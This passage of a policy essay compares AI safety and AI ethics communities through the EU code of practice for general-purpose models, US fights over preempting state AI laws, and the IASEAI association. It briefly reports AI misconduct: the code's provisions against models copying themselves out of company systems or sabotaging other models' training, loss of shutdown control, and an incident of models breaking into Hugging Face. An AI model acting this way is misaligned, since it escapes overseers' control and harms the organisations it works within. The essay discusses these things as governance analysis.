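Their letter quotes the definition's words about fundamental rights but leaves out "specific to the high-impact capabilities", the main support for the narrow reading. A court would normally give the definition more weight than the preamble. But the narrow reading has a consequence that legislators seem unlikely to have wanted. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that, by its makers' account, took too little computation to meet the threshold. The Commission could still designate it because of its many users. On the narrow reading, DeepSeek would then have to assess only risks specific to frontier capabilities, even though the Commission had designated the model for its reach.

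Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also cite research showing that advanced models still discriminate, but covertly. If covert bias is specific to advanced models, it could meet even the narrow test.

### From six risks to four

The code is voluntary, but *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, calls it the default way for providers to show that they comply with the act. About 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and officials, including ALLAI, took part in the drafting. Nine independent experts led the work on the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. They published three drafts before the final version.

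| Version | Risks every signatory must treat as systemic | Discrimination | Other risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Six | On the list | Signatories may add them |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Five | On the list | Signatories must consider them |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Four | Optional | Optional |
| Final code, 10 July 2025 | Four | Signatories must consider it | Signatories must consider them |

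Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed five categories of risk: "Cyber offence", "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks", "Large-scale, harmful manipulation", "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" and "Loss of human oversight". The list had fallen from six only because the drafters merged automated AI research with loss of control. Their examples of discrimination included the widespread use of models in important automated decisions, which would include hiring. The third draft kept the other four categories in some form but moved discrimination to a list that signatories could ignore. That list also included privacy, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material, as well as major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure, two risks that many safety researchers care about.

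The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had already complained that the first draft neglected documented harms to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* applied the distraction argument to compliance work, warning that effort spent on some of the listed risks would leave too little for risks with better evidence. This version of the argument is more plausible than the one about public opinion, since a company's compliance team can't investigate everything.

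After the third draft, 16 organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Article 19, sent the Commission a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They feared that companies would now choose which risks to look for instead of investigating what their models might do. Outside evaluators would then check only the risks the companies had chosen, and businesses building on a model might learn nothing about any others.

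### Why the drafters cut the list

The letter's signatories attribute three reasons to the drafters and answer each.

The first was that the drafters wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks did not seriously address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's omitted bias. This is a good argument that the frameworks don't satisfy the law. The same gaps also help to explain the outcome. Companies had already written policies on weapons, hacking and loss of control, partly because safety researchers had spent years asking for them, so a code that required the same things would add little to their work.

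The drafters' second reason was that risks to rights arise more clearly in a finished product than in the model underneath it. This is partly right, since an employer can test how the hiring chatbot ranks real applicants, while the model's developer may not know that anyone is using it for hiring. But some causes of discrimination and abuse lie in the training data, which often only the developer can inspect. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared a general-purpose model to a car engine, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every car that contains it. The comparison works best for defects that are the same in every product, whereas a model biased against older applicants might do no harm in a weather app.

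The third reason was the narrow reading of "systemic risk". In a statement that accompanies the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs call a risk's link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. Zacherl (2025), one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the statement in *Code of Practice*.

The second draft had set out a broader test, whose criteria included whether model providers could assess a risk and whether anyone had shown how. The drafters thought discrimination met this test. The law did not change between December and March, so they must have weighed these considerations differently or responded to something else.

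### What the final chapter requires

The final code names four "specified systemic risks":

- **"Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear"**: helping people to cause attacks or accidents with such materials.
- **"Loss of control"**: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **"Cyber offence"**: helping attackers to carry out large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
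- **"Harmful manipulation"**: distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must assess all four. They must also list other risks that could be systemic, drawing on the code's examples, which include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and sexual images made without consent. This was a concession to critics of the third draft. Benifei told the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that he and others had secured important provisions on fundamental rights (*European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*).

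However, a company can drop a risk from this second list. Suppose its model powers hundreds of hiring chatbots. The company must consider discrimination and decide whether that risk meets the three conditions in the act's definition. If it decides that discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, it doesn't have to assess the risk further. Otherwise, it must describe how the harm might happen, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It can't drop any of the four specified risks this way.

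A company must also report incidents in which its model's involvement leads to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It has 15 days to do so after learning of the model's role, compared with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A company may therefore have to report discrimination by its model even though the rules did not require it to test for discrimination.

The AI security community may have lost the least in the drafting. The chapter covers attacks that a model helps to carry out under "cyber offence", and attacks on the model itself under a separate commitment. That commitment has its own basis in the act, so it does not depend on how anyone interprets "systemic risk". The code describes outside attackers in unusual detail, as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A model is exempt from the commitment if a more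 capable model is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

The code also counts AI models among possible insider threats. Developers must guard against a model copying itself out of the company's systems or sabotaging the training of another model. Like the joint list of AI security priorities from 2026, the code makes loss of control partly a job for security staff. Neither AI safety nor AI security has a comparable link to work on discrimination.

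### Two timetables

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The high-risk rules were due to start on the same day, but an amending regulation known as the digital omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them.

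| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | In force, with new bans since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
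| High-risk systems built into products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The delay for hiring software is 16 months. Before the amendment passed, Agent Liability EU expected the rights assessment to be delayed until the same date (*Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained 2026*, 2026).

The delay also weakens the drafters' second reason for cutting the list, which was that they could leave discrimination largely to the companies that turn models into products because the high-risk rules would soon bind those companies. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, four months after the code was final. Until December 2027, the developer of a model can decide that discrimination isn't a systemic risk, and the developer of a hiring chatbot has no duty under the act to check for it. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but a rejected applicant usually has to suspect unfair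 treatment before using them.

Ethics rules have advanced as well as safety rules. The omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI oversight enters the stage of real enforcement"). Rights groups had objected when the code's drafters made those two risks optional, and the ban deals with them much more firmly than a code could. The omnibus also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help auditors, who can't easily find out whether a chatbot disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it.

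The power to enforce also means little without staff. The drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Just before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. The Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. National authorities, which will do much of the work of enforcing the high-risk rules, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervision.

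### Rivalry or lobbying

The best evidence for rivalry is the background of the people who led the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, chaired the group on technical measures. Two of the vice-chairs had helped to build Britain's AI Safety Institute and a third came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the safety group FAR.AI. These people may well have found the four remaining risks the most natural to keep. But the same team had listed discrimination in the first two drafts, so its background alone can't explain why it dropped discrimination in the third.

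Some safety groups did not welcome the change either. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on the risks of advanced AI, signed the rights groups' letter. IAPP reports that civil-society groups and safety advocates thought the drafters had conceded too much to technology companies, while industry groups thought the code too restrictive. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomed the final chapter for its requirements on companies rather than for its omissions.

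Industry pressure explains more. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe a workshop in March 2025 at which a participant said the code had to be less demanding on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI. The third draft also dropped the numerical performance indicators the second had proposed for measuring compliance, which made the safety commitments harder to check. Drafters who were simply trading ethics for safety would have had no reason to do that. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports extensive lobbying by American and European companies, although the losses it mentions are in transparency and copyright. None of these accounts identifies a company that asked for discrimination to be removed from the list.

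Meta refused to sign the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, accepting the duties on weapons and loss of control but not those on copyright and transparency. xAI's choice fits the idea that the four risks survived partly because they were the easiest for companies to accept. If so, safety researchers benefited from having persuaded the companies earlier and did not have to argue against anyone else's risks in Brussels.

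The postponement of the high-risk rules has even less to do with rivalry between the communities. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the official reason was that companies should have technical standards and guidelines before the rules bind them. Providers of general-purpose models could use the code in the meantime. The high-risk rules also affect employers, banks, schools and manufacturers across Europe, so many more businesses had a reason to want a delay than the 5 to 15 companies the drafters had in mind.

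Ethicists and safety researchers were still competing for legal priority in one sense, because the drafters wanted a short list and each category made it longer. Rights groups may get another chance, because the drafters recommended reviewing the code regularly, perhaps every two years. A review in July 2027 would fall about five months before the high-risk rules begin, too early to know whether those rules catch the discrimination that the code leaves to them.

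## Alliances over American state AI laws

In Europe, rights groups and safety researchers wanted different entries on one short list of risks, but in the United States they had a proposal to oppose together. In May 2025, a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban would have suspended rules on biased hiring software and deepfakes, along with any future rules on catastrophic risks, and Congress had no general AI law to replace them.

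### Agreeing on the measure and not the reason

In 2021 the AI policy researchers Stix and Maas proposed that the ethics and safety communities cooperate through incompletely theorized agreements, in which people support the same measure without settling their differences of principle. Such an agreement later let both communities back the EU's rules for general-purpose models, as one had let governments back the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An ethicist and a safety researcher could both support a law requiring companies to report serious incidents, the ethicist to document discrimination and the safety researcher to get early warning of a system escaping control.

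Stix and Maas set two conditions for such agreements. The underlying disagreement has to be hard to resolve soon, and the practical problem has to be urgent. They admit that these agreements are fragile and may collapse when the technology changes, or may cut short an argument that would have led both sides to a better policy. They most fear agreement on a phrase like "responsible AI development", which ends the argument without committing anyone to anything.

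Stix and Maas think cooperation is worth these risks because a united community has more influence on policy than a divided one, and they offer three historical cases. One is a 2003 argument in print between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley about whether tiny machines could build things molecule by molecule. They say the quarrel left the public with a caricature of nanotechnology and wasted a chance to interest politicians in its responsible development. But it can't have deterred politicians much, because President George W. Bush signed a law in the month the exchange appeared that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology, including research on its social effects.

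The second case is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed safety standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Stix and Maas say the participants' openness made public debate better informed. But the organisers got agreement partly by keeping biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which is a discouraging precedent for ethicists.

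Missile defence is the best of the three. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists jointly opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, which they thought would upset nuclear deterrence. They agreed on concrete goals, built relationships with American officials and kept in touch with Soviet scientists. In 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed a treaty limiting the systems. Both governments also had their own reasons to avoid an expensive arms race, so it is hard to say how much the scientists' unity contributed.

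Three cases picked to illustrate a claim are a weak test of it. A better test would include divided communities that got their way and united ones that failed. It would also have to allow for the possibility that experts unite more easily behind a policy that officials already favour.

### 141 organisations against a ban

The 2025 fight is a fourth case, and a closer one. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter on the National Consumer Law Center's website, has 141 signatories. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The signatories expected to disagree about other parts of the budget bill that contained the ban, but wrote that on this provision "we are united". The harms they listed ranged from higher rents to help with making biological weapons. The DAIR Institute and Data & Society signed, as did two groups close to AI safety, Americans for Responsible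 Innovation (ARI) and Encode, a youth organisation formerly called Encode Justice. None of the 141 works mainly on computer security, though they did mention cyberattacks on infrastructure.

The opponents' reasons varied widely. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* collects some of them. Unions explained theirs in a joint letter published by the AFL-CIO (2025), the main American union federation. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) covers another letter, from more than 50 civil-rights groups.

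| Opponents | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Child-safety groups, such as Common Sense Media | The ban would undo state protections for children who use social media and AI companions |
| Unions, such as the Teamsters | States could no longer protect workers from harmful uses of AI |
| Civil-rights groups, such as the NAACP | It would end state efforts against algorithmic discrimination |
| Consumer groups, such as the Consumer Federation of America | It put technology companies' profits ahead of the people they harm |
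| Social conservatives, such as the Institute for Family Studies | It would cancel laws against AI-generated pornography |
| AI safety groups, such as Encode | States had to be able to respond to new risks, with deepfakes and fraud as the first examples |
| State legislators of both parties | It took away powers that belong to the states |

Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption* counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among the state legislators who wrote to Congress, with all 50 states represented.

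Dario Amodei of Anthropic had a more conditional objection. He thought AI might change the world within two years, so a ten-year ban was far too blunt, especially without a plan for a federal response. A good federal law could have satisfied him, but not someone who thought that states should always be free to go further than Congress. In the summer of 2025 this difference didn't matter, because the ban came with no federal law.

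On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted to keep it, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). The margin exaggerates how many senators the alliance had persuaded. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, also voted to remove it, according to IAPP, presumably because it had already lost. The ban failed because Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, backed out of a deal with Cruz for a five-year version with exceptions, less than a day after agreeing to it. She told MeriTalk that the deal could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

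Several groups had attacked the exceptions that day. The compromise spared only state laws that did not place a "disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* pointed out that a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design. ARI, a group that worries about advanced AI, made the musicians' case by warning that the compromise would endanger even the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices from imitation. The example was a shrewd one to put before a senator from Tennessee, because the act is a Tennessee law.

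Still, the ban would probably have failed without the safety community. Its groups were a tiny share of the signatories, and the senator whose change of mind mattered most spoke about children and artists. The vote fits Stix and Maas's description of how people can act together without settling their differences, but it is weaker evidence that unity between the safety and ethics communities in particular changed the result.

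### Laws with fewer friends

Alliances for a particular law have been smaller. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California (which works on economic inequality) and the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Mozilla and Hugging Face worried about its effect on open-source developers.

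Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for critical decisions or in risky settings. An ethicist could have made the same objection, since a cheap hiring chatbot can do a lot of harm. Mozilla had doubts about the bill but still defended states' right to pass such laws by signing the 2025 letter against the federal ban.

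A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which left out SB 1047's duty of care, audits and shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers who raise such risks. Encode and Economic Security California sponsored this bill too. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a legal researcher who calls himself "an AI safety guy", approves of the law's light-touch approach but says it lets xAI comply by publishing a brief, general document and leaves California no realistic way to demand more.

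New York made a similar retreat within a year. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that became law in December has much the same transparency rules as SB 53. Illinois then brought back one element of SB 1047, outside audits, in a bill that passed almost unanimously, according to Fortune (2026). Bullock expects little from these audits unless the federal government steps in, because the companies will pay their own auditors, who will therefore have a reason to be lenient, and Illinois can't run a detailed audit programme for firms in other states.

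These laws address a concern of security researchers by requiring developers to report the theft of a model's weights, but they do very little about the concerns of ethicists. For example, a hiring chatbot built on a model that complies with all three laws could still mark down applicants from certain neighbourhoods.

The best-known state law on that problem, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, has fared worse. It dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The 2025 alliance had stopped Congress from cancelling laws like this one, but xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with one based mainly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) as complaining that the new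 act removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

The safety laws have probably spread because they require little, and only from a handful of companies. Colorado's act, like the EU's high-risk rules, affected far more businesses and met more resistance.

### From a ban to a bargain

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced another joint letter, signed by parents' groups, unions, artists and environmentalists, among others. Congress took the provision out, and in December President Trump signed an executive order instead. The order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. EPIC replied that a president has no power to cancel state laws.

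The campaign for preemption is also an alliance, and its members, like their opponents, don't need a common philosophy to work together. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market advocacy group, signed a coalition letter alongside tax campaigners, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and an association of senior citizens.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered the opponents a compromise in their draft Great American AI Act. The bill would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and submit to outside audits, and renewed a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. In exchange, states could not "specifically" regulate the development of AI models for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office expected this to override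 the three state safety laws and a California law that makes developers summarise their training data.

The alliance held in opposing the draft Great American AI Act. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), more than 130 groups accepted that parts of the draft were worthwhile but called them "wrapping" for a ban on state regulation. The leaders of two unions answered "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. ARI's president called preemption a "generational mistake". Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety rules anyone had proposed, but opposed it because nobody could predict which state laws the courts would strike down. He wrote that if it clearly replaced only the three state safety laws, most of the safety community and some other opponents, such as child-safety advocates, would support it or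 stay neutral.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced something close to that in July. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the intended targets. States could still regulate how companies use and deploy AI, which would include the hiring chatbot.

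Many safety groups became more favourable. Bullock called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Encode's general counsel called it a step in the right direction. Both comments appear in *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which quotes no union or civil-rights organisation. Because it is a sponsor's collection of praise, it is poor evidence of who objects, and the unions' "Hard no" was to the June draft. Still, the reaction is roughly what Bullock had predicted.

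Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that state laws would lapse immediately and permanently, while the federal audit system would take years to build. ARI also fears that loose drafting could let courts strike down laws that protect patients and consumers from unsafe AI.

The groups that welcomed the act cannot fairly be accused of deserting their allies, because the laws they were willing to trade were mostly ones their own community had asked for, and the narrower wording removed much of the threat to everyone else's laws. On 19 November Trahan proposed going further by letting states keep any rules more protective than the federal ones. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide which rules are more protective. The act has not yet had a vote, and Democrats take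 over the House in January.

### A common politics of power

Gideon Futerman, who studied solar geoengineering before turning to AI, argued in 2023 that the two communities should do more than defend shared positions. In his view, nearly all the harms of AI arise because a few companies can make decisions that affect everyone without being accountable to anyone. He argued that these companies impose risks on people who never agreed to them, whether their models are stupid or close to superintelligent. He wanted a broad coalition to restrict research on more powerful systems, and pointed out that much smaller coalitions had held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade.

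Some evidence suggests that the communities can agree on what to ask for as well as on what to stop. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) publishes a letter, led by labour groups, that asks for federal protection against discrimination and other harms from AI at work. The Future of Life Institute added its name in May 2026, only after the organisers had delivered the letter, but no impending ban forced it to sign.

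Critics usually object that coalitions as broad as Futerman's dilute their members' aims. A group that wants audits for racial bias and a group that wants limits on training runs can both denounce unaccountable companies, but when they draft a bill together, each has to work on the other's clause or leave it out. Futerman could reply that weaker companies would find it harder to resist either demand. That is plausible, but someone would still have to campaign for each demand.

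The communities may also disagree about whose power to fear. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A safety researcher may see this as the most valuable part of the bill, but someone who worries about concentrated power has to ask how a hostile administration would use that authority, particularly after the government used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, as Bullock recounts.

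Defensive alliances avoid most of these arguments. It is hard to tell from this case whether they outlast the threat, because the threat has never gone away for long. Demand Progress assembled many of the same groups three times in little more than a year, so they evidently stay in touch between fights. But they were most united against the crudest proposals. A ten-year ban with nothing in return gave nobody a reason to negotiate. The FRONTIER Act, however, offered safety groups much of what they wanted, and several were soon discussing improvements with its sponsors. A similar offer in 2025 might have divided the alliance before the Senate voted.

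The Senate's 99–1 vote against the proposed ban on state AI laws did not give those laws any legal protection, so their defenders have to win again every time someone in Congress revives the ban. The scientists who opposed missile defence, by contrast, won a treaty that lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

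## The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most deliberate attempt so far to integrate the AI safety and AI ethics communities, and its founders put both in its name. It has a permanent membership, a president and a yearly conference, so it doesn't depend on a threat to bring people together. Opponents of federal preemption, by contrast, had to reassemble their alliance each time the threat came back.

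### Who runs it and who pays

Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, chaired the steering committee that began setting up IASEAI in May 2024. According to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with IASEAI, governments' progress towards cooperation on AI had stalled after the 2023 British summit, and the committee wanted to give civil society a global voice. The founders incorporated IASEAI as a non-profit in November 2024, and it now has more than 2,000 members. Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* lists Russell as president and Mark Nitzberg as interim executive director.

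IASEAI has two aims. The first, which the safety and ethics communities share, is to get enforceable rules that go further than the industry's own promises. The second is to establish the technical foundations of "provably safe and ethical AI", where safety and ethics are harder to combine. An engineer can at least say what it would mean to prove that a shutdown command always works. To prove that a hiring chatbot is fair, people must first agree on a definition of fairness, and some common definitions usually can't all be met at once.

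Some of the association's money comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a grant of $1.85 million for general support, and its 2026 notice of the same title records another of $1.95 million. An ethicist might wonder how independent the association can be, because the institute published the pause letter that several leading ethicists rejected. But general support leaves IASEAI free to choose its own projects, and the association has given ethicists some influence over them.

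IASEAI's Council develops the association's policies. The Council's Community Committee includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM. CDAC's director, Helen McElhinney, will chair a working group on people's right to know when AI shapes decisions about them. Ethicists have campaigned for years for such a right, which could help, for example, a job applicant ranked by a chatbot.

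Mitchell's membership is notable because in 2023 she was one of the sharpest critics of the letter Russell signed. Sitting on a committee also takes more work than signing a statement. But the Council has other committees for research, policy and education. If ethicists sit mostly on the community committee and safety researchers on the research committee, the two groups could share an association without influencing each other's work much.

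Organisations can join the association with less commitment. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is also an affiliate, but that is weak evidence that its philosophers now work with safety engineers.

### Two conferences in Paris

IASEAI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the Paris AI Action Summit. The OECD's *artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) listed the OECD's secretary-general and three Nobel laureates among the speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa. CDAC says the event drew thousands of participants, a figure that probably includes people who watched online.

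The main stage was fairly balanced. ICT4Peace, a group that works on technology and peace, describes ten speakers in its account. Five spoke mainly as AI scientists or about advanced AI: Hinton, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Ressa, Stiglitz, Mitchell and the scholar Kate Crawford dealt with the media, economic risk, ethical development and sustainability. Amandeep Singh Gill of the United Nations spoke about governance.

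The specialised sessions leaned much further towards safety. ICT4Peace lists their topics as global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment, interpretability and the control of real systems. Manipulation and global coordination also concern ethicists, but the list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include fairness, discrimination or accountability. An attendee from the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety rules, had a similar impression, writing in *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the event had "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety".

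The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. This time the conference had peer-reviewed proceedings, in which IASEAI (2026) explains how it tried to mix the fields. The organisers built the 15 parallel-track sessions around questions that no field could answer alone, such as how to protect vulnerable users and what part AI should play in war or democratic debate, instead of giving alignment, fairness and policy separate sessions. Each session closed with a moderated discussion so that people would argue in front of an audience rather than in private.

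Researchers submitted 300 papers, and reviewers who did not know the authors' names helped to choose 92 of them. The published volume contains 57 in full. IASEAI put only abstracts online for the other 35, whose authors chose not to publish in the volume or could not. There were also 33 selected talks, five panels and a day of workshops.

### Twenty-five papers in a row

A session on vulnerable users can still consist of a safety paper followed by an ethics paper. The published papers give a rough idea of how often researchers combined the two subjects in a single paper. The table sorts 25 consecutive papers in IASEAI's proceedings, from pages 369 to 723, by subject, judging from their titles.

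| Main subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 9 | Stealth in frontier models; a treaty to prevent premature superintelligence; a simulator for self-driving cars |
| AI ethics | 5 | Greenwashing by AI companies; fairness in recommendations; legal protection under the EU's AI Act |
| Safety and ethics together | 4 | Safety tests for chatbots used by people with psychosis; opaque AI in mental health support; social and technical problems in risk assessment; Roytburg and Miller's study of the divide |
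| Privacy | 2 | Privacy checks by several AI agents; a language model with differential privacy |
| Neither, or unclear | 5 | Foreign data centres; foot complications in diabetic patients |

Few other conferences would print a treaty on superintelligence and a study of greenwashing in the same volume, but most of the papers stay within one field. Even the count of four in the joint row is generous, since only Roytburg and Miller's title names both fields. The two papers on mental health are in that row because they apply a familiar safety topic (testing or interpretability) to people whom a system might hurt.

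No title in this part of the volume is clearly about defending AI systems from attackers, though one of the nine safety papers deals with how further training can weaken a model's safeguards. IASEAI lists security among the subjects that belong together, but its name doesn't mention security.

Another reader might put several papers in a different row, and a title can leave out much of what a paper contains. Taking the papers in alphabetical order by author should be nearly as good as sampling at random, but 25 is a small sample. By the usual statistical standard, the full volume of 57 could contain between 4 and about 17 joint papers.

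It is harder to tell whether the people mix. Only two researchers, Jaime Fernández Fisac and Duy P. Nguyen, wrote more than one of the 25 papers, and they wrote both of theirs together, on safety. After one volume of proceedings, it is too early to test for integration, which would require following the researchers for several years to see whether people who first met at IASEAI went on to write together.

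### The case for a single field

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that technical research alone could not make advanced AI safe. Their article, "AI safety on whose terms?", called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it.

Suppose the company with the hiring chatbot corrects the reward that taught it to leave night shifts out of job descriptions, and engineers find nothing wrong when they test the model again. A sociotechnical study would also examine the working conditions of the recruiter who is supposed to check the chatbot's work. If she has 40 seconds for each applicant and has to justify every change to her manager, she will approve almost anything, and she will miss the next defect as easily as she missed the last one. The same reasoning applies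 to preventing catastrophes, because an off-switch is of little use if the operators would lose their jobs for pressing it.

Research on explainable AI shows what can go wrong without such studies. As Bo and colleagues recount, engineers developed ways to explain a model's answers because they assumed explanations would help people work with it. Experiments later found that explanations could make people rely on the model too much and reach worse decisions. Testing the model on its own could not have revealed this. It is the best evidence for the sociotechnical view, because the engineers were trying to help users and their assumption was still wrong.

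In "AI safety for everyone" (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued instead against defining AI safety by its connection to existential risk. They based this on a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, many of which dealt with practical faults in existing systems, such as vulnerability to attack, and continued older work on the safety of machines. They thought the definition kept out people who came to safety for other reasons, misled the public about what the field does, and turned people who doubt predictions of catastrophe against useful safety measures.

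This is a good argument for letting more people into AI safety, and it fits Silva and Oduro's finding that few safety papers at the big conferences are about catastrophic risks. It's a weaker argument for merging safety with ethics, because a researcher who tests brakes on self-driving cars can join AI safety under the broader definition without learning anything about discrimination. Someone worried about extinction might also object that a definition that covers both brakes and deceptive models doesn't help people decide which to work on first.

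In the paper they presented to IASEAI, Roytburg and Miller go furthest, describing safety as a problem of control and ethics as a problem of justice, and concluding that each needs the other. Their claim that ethics needs safety is convincing, because justice depends on robustness. A fair hiring system, for example, won't stay fair if applicants can trick it with hidden text. But they also write that a "truly safe system must be just", which is true only if safety includes justice by definition. A chatbot that reliably follows an employer's order to reject older applicants is fully under control but unjust.

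### The case against

One objection is that a single field would lose expertise. Someone who can check a proof about reinforcement learning may be unable to judge an interview study. FAccT and AIES have spent eight years finding reviewers who understand measures of fairness or discrimination law, and a joint conference has to find experts in those subjects and many others. This isn't a serious problem while IASEAI runs alongside the specialist conferences, but it would become one if universities or funders decided that a single conference was enough.

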